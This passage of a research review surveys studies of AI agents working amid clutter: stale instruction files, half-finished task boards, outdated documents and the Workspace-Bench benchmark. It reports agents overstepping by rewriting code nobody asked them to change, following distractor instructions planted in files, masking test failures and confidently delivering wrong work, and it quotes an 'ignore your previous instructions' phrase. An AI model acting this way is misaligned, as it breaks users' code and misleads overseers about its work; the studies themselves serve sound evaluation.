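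Trivedi and Schmitt then wrote 33 programming tasks. The instructions describe what the software should do but never name a file or function, so the agent has to find the right place in the code. In one task, the agent has to add a timer label that records which stage of a job failed. Hidden tests check the result through the program's public interface. For 27 tasks, solving the task means working through code that differs between the two versions. The other six are controls, set in code that is identical in both versions.

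Claude Code attempted every task ten times on each version of the code, for 660 runs in total. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and it went back 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret going back to an edited file as a sign of uncertainty about earlier edits.

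The results varied widely around the averages. On 11 of the 27 tasks, the agent used more input tokens on the cleaner side, and the difference for individual tasks ranged from 47% fewer to 44% more. Even across ten runs of the same task on the same side, the most expensive run typically cost about 2.5 times as much as the cheapest. Before averaging, the researchers removed runs that were more than 50% away from the median, 9.7% of the total. This reduces random variation but could also remove some of the runs in which messy code badly misled the agent.

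Two of the tasks show why tidying sometimes fails to save effort. In the messier version of commons-bcel, a Java library, two functions handle every type of instruction, and each is several hundred lines long. In the cleaned version, each of these functions passes the work to about ten named helper functions. The agent could search for the name it needed, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In genie, another project, the cleaning agent added helper functions around a complicated routine for launching jobs but left the routine unchanged. The agent doing the task then used 8% more tokens, because it had more to read and no easier way to find the relevant code. The folders in the document experiments similarly saved work only where they helped the agent find where to look.

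The reduction in input tokens was largest on tasks that involved several parts of a project, where the agent used 10.7% fewer on the cleaner side. On tasks within a single dense region of code, it used 1.8% more.

If untidy code had changed the success rate by 20 points, as on Hermes, the effect would be hard to miss in 660 runs, but a difference of a few points could go undetected. The pass rate on the cleaner side was 6.5 points lower in one repository and 5 points higher in another. The tasks were also fairly easy for the agent, and harder ones might have left it with less effort to spare for the mess. The hidden tests also do not check whether the agent broke something else in the project, which tangled code might well make more likely.

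SonarSource has a commercial interest in clean code, so the finding on pass rates is more believable and the finding on tokens needs more confirmation. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) gives some support to the finding on tokens. In 465 sets of code changes submitted by agents, each additional point on a measure of code quality was associated with 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens for reviewing and fixing the changes. The study observed existing projects rather than running an experiment, and it could not separate this correlation from the size of the files that the agents read.

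### Mess that costs effort and mess that misleads

In every pair of repositories, the messy and clean versions do the same thing. A function of several hundred lines takes effort to read, but an agent that reads it to the end will find out what the program does. By contrast, the workspaces in *DuMateBench* contained conflicting values and historical versions, so an agent could read one of those files carefully and still get the wrong number.

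Some mess only makes the right answer slower to find, while other mess offers a wrong answer that looks right. In the sales manager's folders, the 3,000 holiday photos only slow the search, but the file called sales_q3_final is misleading. *GraphForge* makes much the same distinction, adding both files meant to confuse and "ambient" files that only provide realistic redundancy.

The two kinds of mess should affect results differently. Mess that takes more effort to work through raises the number of turns and tokens but leaves accuracy about the same, as flattening did in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. Misleading mess can lower accuracy without adding effort, as shuffling may have done. It might even reduce turns and tokens, since an agent that opens sales_q3_final first and trusts the name has no reason to open the other three spreadsheets.

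*From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents gather information before they act, added distractor records to the evidence. An agent based on DeepSeek then made 1.65 more information calls per case on average, and one based on GLM made 0.67 more. The probability that they went on to act fell by only a little over two percentage points. This comparison measures whether the agents acted, not whether they acted correctly. In *EarthVerse*, distractor files made no clear difference to the score.

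The extra work caused by clutter makes an agent fail when it uses up the agent's time or budget. Suppose a task takes 15 minutes in a tidy workspace and clutter adds ten minutes of searching. The agent still finishes within the 30-minute limit in *DuMateBench*. If the task takes 25 minutes without clutter, the same delay pushes the agent past the limit, and it may deliver nothing. In the sample of failed runs, 28% of DuMate's failures and 32% of Claude Code's involved incomplete work or an exhausted budget. A longer time limit would rescue many runs of this sort, but it wouldn't help an agent that had already submitted the October figures from the wrong spreadsheet.

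Distractors mislead agents more when they fit the task better. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents with distractors in the form of text that invited them to do something the task did not call for. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of the distractors that contained nothing specific to the task, 68% of those that matched the surrounding workspace and 50% of those that were highly relevant to the task itself. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend. Distractors also seemed more credible when they appeared next to information the agent needed. Whether they appeared in a program's output, code comments or a data file mattered less.

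Many of the agents that acted on a distractor still completed their main task. A grader that checked only the main task would have recorded these runs as successes and missed the unwanted actions.

This helps to explain why the amount of clutter does not reliably predict the damage. *DuMateBench* uses a program to plant distractors by copying and altering the workspace's own files, which produces items that fit the task closely. Ten of those could easily do more harm than a thousand unrelated documents. But *DuMateBench* mixed exact duplicates, corrupted files and conflicting versions and reported a single score, so its results cannot show which of them did the harm. No experiment has yet added the two kinds of mess separately to the same workspaces with the same agent, so the distinction is still an unproven explanation of the conflicting results, though the most likely one.

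The same file can also be either kind, depending on the request. An exact duplicate of a report is harmless when the agent only has to read it, but if the agent has to correct a figure, it may correct the copy that nobody uses. The degraded repositories had similar traps, since editing one copy of repeated logic leaves the others unchanged and editing dead code has no effect. The pass rate still held up, perhaps partly because a programming agent can run the software and see that its change has not worked. An agent that builds a sales summary from the wrong spreadsheet gets no such sign, because the chart still appears and the totals still add up.

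## Experiments with obsolete, conflicting and half-finished material

The outdated files in *DuMateBench* sat among other clutter, and an agent could finish a task without opening any of them. Other experiments put faulty material where the agent is almost sure to encounter it, such as in an instruction file that it always reads or in a half-finished job. The agent then has to recognize the problem and decide what to do about it.

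### Instruction files that contradict the code

Programming agents usually read an instruction file before they start work on a project, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex. Developers use these files to record how to build and test the software and which conventions new code should follow. If the code changes and nobody edits the file, it becomes outdated. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, a guidance file for agents described the dashboard as React 18 for another 13 days and advised against React 19 patterns. Treude and Baltes ran an automatic checker on the instruction files of 356 public repositories, and in 23% of them it flagged references to code that no longer existed.

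Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do with an outdated instruction file. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests and a request for a new feature. In each project, the code followed one set of conventions and the instruction file specified another. For example, the file might specify print, a basic command that writes text to the screen, for progress messages, while every module used logging, a more structured way of recording what a program does. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, each in both directions, so in some projects the file specified logging and the code used print. A model's bias toward one coding style therefore could not explain the overall result. The request described only what the feature should do, and the agent had to choose between the two conventions four or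 five times to add it.

Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) attempted each project twice. They followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%), the existing code in 4.2%, and neither in the rest.

Claude Code mentioned the contradiction between the file and the existing code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. In one reply, it listed existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", so it had noticed the difference and treated the code as wrong. Codex mentioned the contradiction in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. When Xu and Wu restored the original tests, 17 of those 20 runs failed them.

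Xu and Wu also ran every project with one extra sentence in the user's instruction file, which applies to all their projects. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, and neither rewrote existing code. The share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

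### Whether obeying the file is a mistake

Developers train models to give messages from the system and the user priority over text that a tool returns, so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" cannot take control of an agent. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message, with a note that the model must follow it exactly as written. The model receives the code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Xu and Wu argue that an outdated description of the code in CLAUDE.md therefore ranks as an instruction, above the code itself.

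The effect of the added sentence fits this explanation, because the file and its position stayed the same and only the precedence rule was new. But an agent that was unsure which source to prefer would probably have followed the sentence too.

Teams often want the agent to obey the file. Suppose a team starts moving from print to logging by writing the new rule in CLAUDE.md. The file then conflicts with every existing module, just as it would if the rule were years out of date, but this time the agent should follow it. Only the history of the file and the code could show which is newer. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was the outdated source, so they did not measure how often their sentence would make agents ignore a new rule. An agent that took the sentence literally would do so whenever the team had not yet updated the old code.

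On this reading, following the file in new code is defensible, especially if the agent reports the conflict. Codex's rewrites are harder to defend, since nobody had asked for them and most broke the original tests.

Some conventions also affect whether the program is correct. In an earlier experiment, described in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written standard that contradicted the existing code. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it required worse practice, such as calculating money with floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors, instead of the whole cents used in the existing code. By contrast, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money in Xu and Wu's projects.

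Mohammadi and colleagues also found that agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions when the standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard required the worse form. For conventions like these, deleting an outdated rule is better than keeping it, and correcting it is much better than either.

Deleting an outdated line helps less when the line gives a command or a folder. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) compared leaving, correcting and removing each of three real lines that had gone out of date in active projects, over 22 bug-fixing tasks and 732 runs. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old folder in 78 of the 80 runs with that line, but they fixed the bug in nearly every run whether the line was left, corrected or removed.

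With the stale command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. It made just as many when the line was missing, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no extra work for the other model or for the other two lines. One of those lines named a place in the code that no task required, and no agent went there.

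The two experiments on conventions found much more harm, probably because code that uses print where a project wants logging still runs. A missing folder, by contrast, usually produces an error or an empty result, so the agent can search for the new location. Agents could still miss errors, though, because they often shortened the output of the test command in a way that made the shell report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the fix ran no tests.

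### Taking over half-finished work

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 17 scenarios with state conflicts, meaning that the starting state already contains partial, stale or contradictory work. A program fills in details such as the city and the recipient, sets up a matching task board, calendar, inbox and files, and writes the checks. The tested version has 362 tasks, and an agent can issue up to 25 commands in each.

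In one task, the user says something in the setup for a Seattle release is wrong and asks the agent to replace the stale next step and make sure the next step and the "sync", a meeting, are correctly set at the end. The task board holds one low-priority item, "Existing Seattle release follow-up", and the calendar has no meeting for the release. To pass, the agent has to inspect the item, conclude that it is stale, retire it, create a corrected item and add the meeting to the calendar. It fails if it adds the new item but leaves the old one, or if it retires the old item and stops. Lai and colleagues found that agents commonly did one half of the replacement and then finished as though the job were complete.

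The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, had a strict completion rate of 45.3%, and the weakest, Kimi-K2.5, had 35.9%. Results varied far more between kinds of task than between models:

| Main ability tested | Lowest strict completion | Highest strict completion |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding duplicates | 95% | 100% |
| Passing on information | 50% | 81% |
| Filling a gap in existing work | 27% | 79% |
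| Completing a workflow | 29% | 43% |
| Reasoning from several sources | 26% | 41% |
| Repairing a wrong state | 12% | 34% |

The Seattle task belongs to the last group, and its scenario is replacing a wrong state. The best model passed about 17% of the tasks in that scenario, and several models passed none.

The high scores for avoiding duplicates come from tasks in which most of the setup is already correct and the agent mainly has to leave it alone. Agents still created duplicates elsewhere. One task concerns a New York release that already has a board item, a meeting and review notes, and lacks only a handoff file and a recap email. Opus 4.6 passed 90% of tasks of this type, and Kimi-K2.5 passed 17%. According to Lai and colleagues, the difference came from whether the model looked at the existing work before creating anything.

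The same models earned 74% to 82% of the available partial credit, which is a weighted share of the checks they met. Strict completion can still be low at that level, because an agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five checks meets all five on only 33% of tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex earned the most partial credit but came fourth on strict completion. Assuming that a passed task earns full credit, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 70% credit on the tasks it failed, while Opus 4.6 averaged 61% on the tasks it failed.

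Partial credit can also reward an agent for doing nothing. In a similar task about a Berlin release, the checks include whether an existing board item is still there and whether the agent has avoided creating a duplicate, and an idle agent would pass both. For the Seattle task, partial credit is a poor guide to usefulness because a board that shows both the old and the new next step may confuse the team more than a board that shows only the old one.

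*ClawForge* has no control run in a clean workspace, so its scores do not show how much the existing work lowered performance. The tasks are demanding in other ways too, although Lai and colleagues attribute the difficulty entirely to that work. The reference solutions take five to nine commands, and the Seattle request does not specify the correct next step. A control for that task could start with an empty board and ask the agent to create the same item and meeting. The seven models tested are older than today's best, so newer ones may well score higher.

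Lai and colleagues wrote their scenarios themselves, and real half-finished work may be less orderly. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, instead replays real researchers' sessions up to a chosen point, so an agent may start with partly written code, tests that do not yet pass or the logs of an interrupted run.

### Old versions that search brings back

An agent that searches a document store can receive an old version of a document without knowing that a newer one exists. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) present a system that records which versions an organization has approved and gives agents only those. To test it, they took six documents, such as instructions for handling technical incidents, and wrote an archived version of each that contradicted the current one on five facts. They then asked 30 questions about those facts.

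Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 97% of 30 questions correctly when *ContextNest* chose the documents. With a keyword search limited to current versions, it answered 90% correctly, and it did slightly better, at 93%, when the search also covered old versions. These figures correspond to 29, 27 and 28 correct answers, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

The model did fail in the expected way on one question, confidently giving the archived document's answer when asked which error format the organization's programming interfaces use. Another question was lost because the keyword search missed the right document, a problem unrelated to old versions. The first author works for PromptOwl, the company that owns *ContextNest*, and Sulpovar and colleagues present the result as a demonstration rather than a benchmark. The result gives little reason to think that merely having old versions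 in a search index does much harm.

There is stronger evidence that an old document can mislead a model when it is the only one supplied. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. They first recorded which questions each model answered correctly without a document. Adding a single outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, these figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a more recent model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

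For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date of the question, so that the old document was still valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models' answers changed only modestly. When the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

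If this carries over to workspaces, a note such as "replaced by sales_q3_v2 on 4 October" should help an agent more than file dates. The error rates probably do not carry over, because a model may have learned current medical guidance in training but will not have learned a company's northern sales figures. However, an agent in a workspace can open the other spreadsheets and compare them.

A record of which documents have been replaced can mislead if it has gaps. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked LLM judges to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards. From these alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. The researchers then added a line from an official-looking record, edited to omit the replacement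 so that the old standard appeared to be in force. With that line added, Gemini caught one outdated citation, GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 17 to 9.

Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of these catches, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that were still valid. As with the instruction files, the models followed an official source over evidence that they could otherwise use.

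### Instructions that belong to another job

*No More, No Less* found that agents follow unrelated instructions more often when those instructions resemble the task. Its tests moved a piece of necessary information from the user's request to a file or program output that the agent would probably read, and placed an unrelated instruction beside it. An agent would do unwanted work if it trusted everything there and would fail the task if it ignored everything.

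Each agent's score is the product of two rates. The first is how often it solved the task after seeing the useful information, counting only tasks it could solve with the full request. The second is how often it resisted the distractor. GPT-5.5 had rates of 85% and 27%, for a score of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 had rates of 77% and 94%, for a score of 72%, although the two models solved about the same share of the original tasks. In one run, Opus declined the stray instruction because it was "not from the user".

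Putting the useful information next to the distractor raised the rate of unwanted actions by 9 to 19 percentage points in the two models tested this way. Filtering out stray instructions was not a good remedy. On GPT-5.4 mini, one filter reduced the rate of unwanted actions from 65% to 3%, but it also removed the useful information, so the share of tasks solved fell from 36% to 1%.

### Noticing a conflict and resolving it

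Claude Code's replies about the instruction files show that an agent can notice a conflict without resolving it correctly. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether an agent identifies a conflict, tries to resolve it with another tool call, and tells the user about any remaining uncertainty. It includes tasks without a conflict, so an agent cannot score well by reporting one every time.

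Agents mentioned the competing answers most often in the first tenth of a run, and several did little to follow up. Some of the more accurate agents recognized a conflict while working but then gave a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. Adding a system prompt often made agents admit uncertainty more but made them somewhat less accurate. It is also difficult to measure whether an agent has recognized a conflict. The human annotators who checked the judge's labels agreed with each other on this in only 76% of the turns they assessed.

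A model that doesn't mention a conflict in its instructions may still have noticed it. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models received instructions to adopt two incompatible personas. They acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether they could satisfy both, but in only 22% of ordinary answers.

The reply format can also keep a model from reporting a conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents when information in their memory conflicted with a written procedure. In 89% of 1,383 runs, the agent did not mention the conflict, and in 5.9% it stopped to ask. When the models acted, nearly all of them produced only a tool call, with no other text. Shah and colleagues gave their judges an option to report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations whose replacement was missing from the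 record, but the other judges rarely or never used it.

Models also differ in how they respond to missing facts. Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every fact a task required. With an Opus model, Claude Code reported in all eight runs that it could not proceed, but with a Sonnet model it did so in only two of eight. Codex with GPT-5 never reported the problem and instead delivered confident, wrong work.

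An agent can work around a conflict without fixing its cause. In the runs that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied, agents worked around the old test folder within a few calls, but none corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would read the same incorrect instruction. Grading only the finished work doesn't detect this, and it gives no credit for a useful warning. If an agent uses sales_q3_final and tells the manager that sales_q3_v2 gives a different northern figure, the summary is still wrong, but the manager knows what to check before sending it.

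## A benchmark made of five cluttered workspaces

The experiments with outdated instruction files and half-finished task boards each isolated one kind of mess. *Workspace-Bench*, which Tang and colleagues released in May 2026, combines many kinds. It places an agent in a large workspace with nested folders, old versions and implicit dependencies, and gives it an office task. The team, based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the technology company ByteDance, calls the ability it tests "workspace learning". The Workspace-Bench documentation divides this into four skills: identifying relations between files, reasoning about them, using them to complete a task, and updating files without making them inconsistent.

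The benchmark has five workspaces, each for a different job at an internet company: operations manager, logistics manager, product manager, researcher and backend developer (a programmer who works on the server side of software). Together they hold 20,476 files of 74 types in 3,299 folders. They range from 1,379 files for the product manager to 11,020 for the researcher.

Even the researcher's workspace is much smaller than the personal collections that Dinneen and colleagues measured. But 73% of the benchmark's files are spreadsheets or documents, a much larger share than in those collections. That comes to about 3,000 per workspace, roughly the number of text documents in a real collection of 50,000 files. The folders go at most eight levels deep, about half the depth of the real folder trees.

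### Building the workspaces

Tang and colleagues built each workspace from the top down, reasoning that people first set up folders to suit their work and then fill them. They started with a profile of each worker's responsibilities, usual workflows, file habits and specialist vocabulary. Agents then used the profile to generate a tree of folders. A researcher might have folders for literature, experiments and results, and a developer might have folders for source code, tests and documentation. At this stage the team also added structural noise, such as redundant folders, ambiguous names and archives.

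Next, an agent collected public material to suit each empty folder, including research papers, code repositories, reports, spreadsheets and slides. Language models then wrote files that connected this material, such as an email discussing one of the papers, meeting notes that mention a design document, or a report based on one of the spreadsheets. Some files exist in several versions, with names like report_v1, report_reviewed and report_final.

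Finally, experts checked that the folders suited the job, that the files belonged where they were, and that the planted relations could support useful tasks.

### Turning office work into tasks

The tasks come more directly from real work than the files do. Participants in an internal questionnaire described jobs they needed done, the inputs they would supply and the output they wanted. Experts condensed the answers into 154 scenarios. Elsewhere, Tang and colleagues say the scenarios came from Lark, ByteDance's workplace software. In one scenario, a worker combines client profiles, purchase histories and records of past contact to score customers and recommend products to them.

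Twenty-five annotators with backgrounds matching the five jobs turned these scenarios into 388 tasks. For each task, an annotator wrote the request, listed the files it requires, produced a reference answer and wrote 6 to 30 grading criteria. The benchmark has 7,399 criteria. About 55% concern the result, 25% concern basics such as the name, format and location of the output file, and 20% concern how the agent worked. One task is to produce a global product strategy based on sales, product, logistics and customer data. It requires nine files and has 25 criteria, 21 of them about the result.

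The annotators also drew a dependency graph for each task. Each point in the graph is a file that the agent has to use, and each arrow runs from one file to another that depends on it. For the sales summary, arrows would run from the corrected spreadsheet, the newer template and the finance department's email to the finished document. Another arrow would run from the email to the corrected spreadsheet, because the email explains the correction. On average, a graph has 4.7 files and 5.1 arrows. About a third of the tasks have no more than two arrows, and 29% have six or more.

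Each task also has labels for the abilities it requires, and most tasks require several:

| Ability | What the agent has to do | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace exploration | Search the folders and pick out relevant files | 67.5% |
| Use of task-supporting files | Find the rules and background that the task assumes | 61.3% |
| Use of result-providing files | Extract and combine the data that go into the answer | 54.4% |
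| Content relations | Connect files that refer to each other or share a subject | 43.8% |
| Mixed file types | Connect information across formats, such as a chart and its spreadsheet | 36.1% |
| Lineage tracing | Work out which versions and copies came from which | 35.1% |

Almost a third of the tasks do not have the exploration label, so the number of surrounding files probably matters less for them.

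The annotators rated 14% of the tasks easy, 53% medium and 33% hard, but it is unclear exactly what these ratings mean because Tang and colleagues define difficulty in three different ways. One definition is based on the abilities a task requires, another on the number of steps and the complexity of the work, and the third on the number of links in the graph. The third would make 34% of the tasks easy.

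### Scoring the work and the choice of files

The main score is the rubric pass rate, calculated over the criteria from all tasks together, so a task with 30 criteria counts five times as much as a task with six. Tang and colleagues also report the share of tasks on which an agent meets at least a given proportion of the criteria, such as 70%, or 100% for strict completion.

A separate score measures whether the agent used the right files. Precision is the share of the files it used that were correct, and recall is the share of the required files that it used. The F1 score combines the two:

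F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the sales summary requires five files: the corrected spreadsheet, the finance email, the newer template, a list of regions and last quarter's report. The agent uses all of these except the email, plus the three other sales spreadsheets and the old template, for a total of eight files. Its precision is 4/8, or 0.5, its recall is 4/5, or 0.8, and its F1 is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62.

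The benchmark scores links in the same way. Here, the correct graph has six links, one from each of the five files to the finished summary and one from the email to the corrected spreadsheet. Suppose the record of the run contains four links, of which two are correct. Precision is again 0.5, but recall is only 2/6, or 0.33, so F1 is 0.40. The email is only one of the five files, but missing it made two of the six links impossible to recover.

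All the systems tested had higher F1 scores for files than for links, which Tang and colleagues take as a sign that agents find it harder to understand how files relate than to identify them. They may be right, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. An agent can't get credit for a link unless it has found both files, so missing one file can mean missing several links.

An LLM judge extracts the links from the record of the run. It accepts a link only if the record shows the agent reading one file and writing the other, or an explicit chain of steps between them. If a script reads five spreadsheets and writes one report, and the record doesn't tie each spreadsheet to the report, the judge has to leave out the uncertain links. An agent that opened the same spreadsheets one by one could get more credit for the same work. The judge also sees the correct graph while it extracts the agent's.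 Its instructions forbid copying the correct graph, but seeing it could still influence borderline decisions in the agent's favor.

Precision can also penalize caution. An agent that opens all four sales spreadsheets to compare them may score lower than one that picks the right spreadsheet by luck. Some systems had good F1 scores but low rubric pass rates because they found the right files and then used them poorly.

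### What the agents scored

Tang and colleagues ran their tests on Workspace-Bench-Lite, a subset of 100 tasks with a mix of jobs, abilities and difficulty similar to the full benchmark's. In their summary, they report that the best system, the DeepAgent harness with the model GLM-5.1, met about 60% of the criteria and that the average was 43.3%. Twenty experts who could use agents as tools met 80.7%.

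One version of the detailed results gives these rubric pass rates, in percent, for seven models in four harnesses:

| Model | Claude Code | DeepAgent | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.6 | 55.9 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.6 | 45.0 | 54.6 | 45.7 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 50.4 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.9 | 38.4 | 47.7 | 49.6 |
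| Seed-2.0-Code | 44.7 | 35.5 | 40.7 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.7 | 38.7 | 29.7 | 33.2 |

These results do not match the summary. The best score is 67.7%, and the 28 scores average 49.2%. Elsewhere, Tang and colleagues report an average of 45.1% for 15 combinations and a best result of "nearly 70%". Part of the discrepancy comes from Opus 4.7, which is the only model to score above 63% and was not included in the 15 combinations. But the same 15 combinations average 47.0% in the detailed results, so the team probably reran or regraded some of the tests and did not update every figure. Depending on the version, the best system met between about 60% and 68% of the criteria.

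The choice of model affected scores more than the choice of harness did. The models' average scores across the four harnesses range from 35% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 64% (Opus 4.7), while the harnesses' averages across the seven models range only from 46% (DeepAgent) to 52% (Claude Code). The best harness depended on the model. DeepAgent had the lowest score with five of the seven models but the highest with GLM-5.1.

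The rate of full completion was much lower. OpenClaw with Opus 4.7 met at least half the criteria on 71 of the 100 tasks, at least 90% on 36, and all of them on 24. No other combination fully completed more than 18. Still, 24 is far more than one would expect if failures were spread evenly. An agent with an independent 68% chance of meeting each of 19 criteria would meet them all on fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. The failures must therefore be concentrated on some of the tasks, much as METR's repeated runs suggested.

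Average scores across the 28 combinations fell as tasks got harder, from 60.0% on easy tasks to 50.8% on medium ones and 41.1% on hard ones. The averages for the 15 combinations were 55.2%, 47.1% and 38.0%, and the paper's introduction gives a fall from 57.6% to 40.5%, so the drop is 17 to 19 points in each set. Two systems hardly declined. DeepAgent with GLM-5.1 scored 63.0%, 62.5% and 61.6%, and Claude Code with GPT-5.4 stayed at about 53%. The figures for easy tasks are the least certain because the subset has only about 14 of them.

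Most systems did best on tasks that involved exploring the workspace or extracting data, and worst on those that involved mixed file types or lineage. DeepAgent with GLM-5.1 met at least 70% of the criteria on nearly half of the exploration tasks but on only about 30% of those with mixed file types. This suggests that agents can usually navigate the folders but have more trouble working out how the files are related. But lineage and mixed formats may not have caused the failures, because tasks with those labels often require other abilities too and may be harder overall.

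Most systems scored higher on the researcher's and backend developer's tasks than on those of the product manager and operations manager, even though the researcher has the largest workspace and the product manager the smallest. Tang and colleagues attribute this to agents being better at running code and handling structured data than at planning from vague requests. On the benchmark's website, they write that the gap between agents and people grows with hidden dependencies, denser file graphs and stricter criteria, but they don't mention the number of files.

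Most failed criteria involved missing content or faulty reasoning, such as a wrong total, and few involved the wrong format. The average run took 36.6 turns and about 551,000 tokens, but longer runs did not reliably meet more criteria. DeepAgent with MiniMax-M2.7 took about 58 turns per task and met 45% of the criteria, while Hermes with GLM-5.1 took fewer than 30 and met more than 55%.

### How to read the experts' score

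The experts received the same requests and workspaces as the agents. The experts' scores did not fall noticeably on hard tasks, which Tang and colleagues attribute to people's ability to see how files are related.

Since the experts could use agents, 80.7% is the result of people and software working together. It shows that most of the criteria are achievable, but not how well a person would do alone or how much of the work the agents did. According to the acknowledgments, one annotation team constructed the tasks and conducted the human tests. If any of the 20 experts helped build the workspaces, they knew them better than a new employee or agent could.

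The experts still missed almost one criterion in five. Some of those misses were probably mistakes, but others may have been reasonable answers that the criteria didn't allow for. The realistic maximum for an agent could therefore be well below 100%, which would make 60% or 68% better than it looks.

### Newer scores

In August 2026, Qwen, the developer of Alibaba's language models, published results on a test it calls "WorkSpaceBench". Claude Fable 5 scored 68.7, Qwen3.8-Max 67.7, Claude Opus 4.8 66.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.6. Qwen does not specify the harness, the set of tasks or the judge, or confirm that this is the benchmark by Tang and colleagues. The official leaderboard doesn't help identify the test, because as of June 2026 it listed only results from the paper or the project's own repository and did not yet verify outside submissions, according to Workspace-Bench's *Evaluation pipeline*.

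If it is the same benchmark, newer models had hardly improved on the 67.7% that Opus 4.7 achieved in OpenClaw. The four scores are also within about three points of each other, while the same models are 12 points apart on JobBench, another agent benchmark in Qwen's list. The models may share a weakness that training had not yet fixed, or some of the criteria may be nearly impossible to meet as the judge applies them. The experts' score makes the second explanation plausible.

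Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) report a better-documented result in *Object-Oriented Harness*. They ran the 100 tasks three times with Gemini 3.5 Flash in a basic harness. On average, it met 25.5% of the rubric criteria, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and fully completed 3.7% of the tasks. A difference of one or two points between single runs, such as that between Hermes and OpenClaw with Opus 4.7, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

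They then had Claude Opus 4.8 write specialized versions of the harness for different groups of tasks, using the 288 tasks outside the subset for practice. Another model chose which version to use for each test task. This raised the rubric pass rate to 39.5% and strict completion to 8.3%. The practice tasks come from the same five workspaces as the test tasks, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with those workspaces.

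Running the basic harness five times on each task and letting Opus 4.8 pick the best attempt, without seeing any grades, worked almost as well (37.7%). The same model in the same harness can evidently do much better on one attempt than another. Scores on a single task can also vary widely between harnesses. On the global product strategy task, Tang and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2.7 met 22 of the 25 criteria in Hermes, 17 in Claude Code, 12 in DeepAgent and none in OpenClaw. An agent that meets none of the criteria, even the basic ones, has probably failed to deliver a usable file, which is a different problem from choosing the wrong version.

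### Five stages of workspace learning

Tang and colleagues also propose five stages, numbered L0 to L4, through which they expect agents to develop. The sales summary shows how the stages differ.

At L0, the agent only gives advice. It tells the manager how to put a sales summary together, and the manager does the work. At L1, the manager names the spreadsheet and the steps, and the agent carries them out without considering how the spreadsheet relates to anything else.

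At L2, the manager supplies several files and the agent works out how they are connected, for example that the finance email explains why two of the spreadsheets disagree. Tang and colleagues write that agents often fail here by choosing an outdated version, because they confuse the age a file's name suggests with its actual age. At L3, which *Workspace-Bench* mainly tests, the manager only asks for the summary, and the agent finds the files and works out the connections itself. At L4, the agent also learns from each task and from changes in the workspace. If the company installed new charting software, the agent would notice and start using it.

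The stages usefully describe how much of the work a user has to do, but they are a prediction, and the benchmark does not test each one separately. Tang and colleagues also suggest that the harness matters more than the model from L2 onward, but their own results suggest the opposite. On hard tasks in the detailed results, the averages differ by up to 32 points between models and up to six points between harnesses.

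### What the scores reveal about clutter

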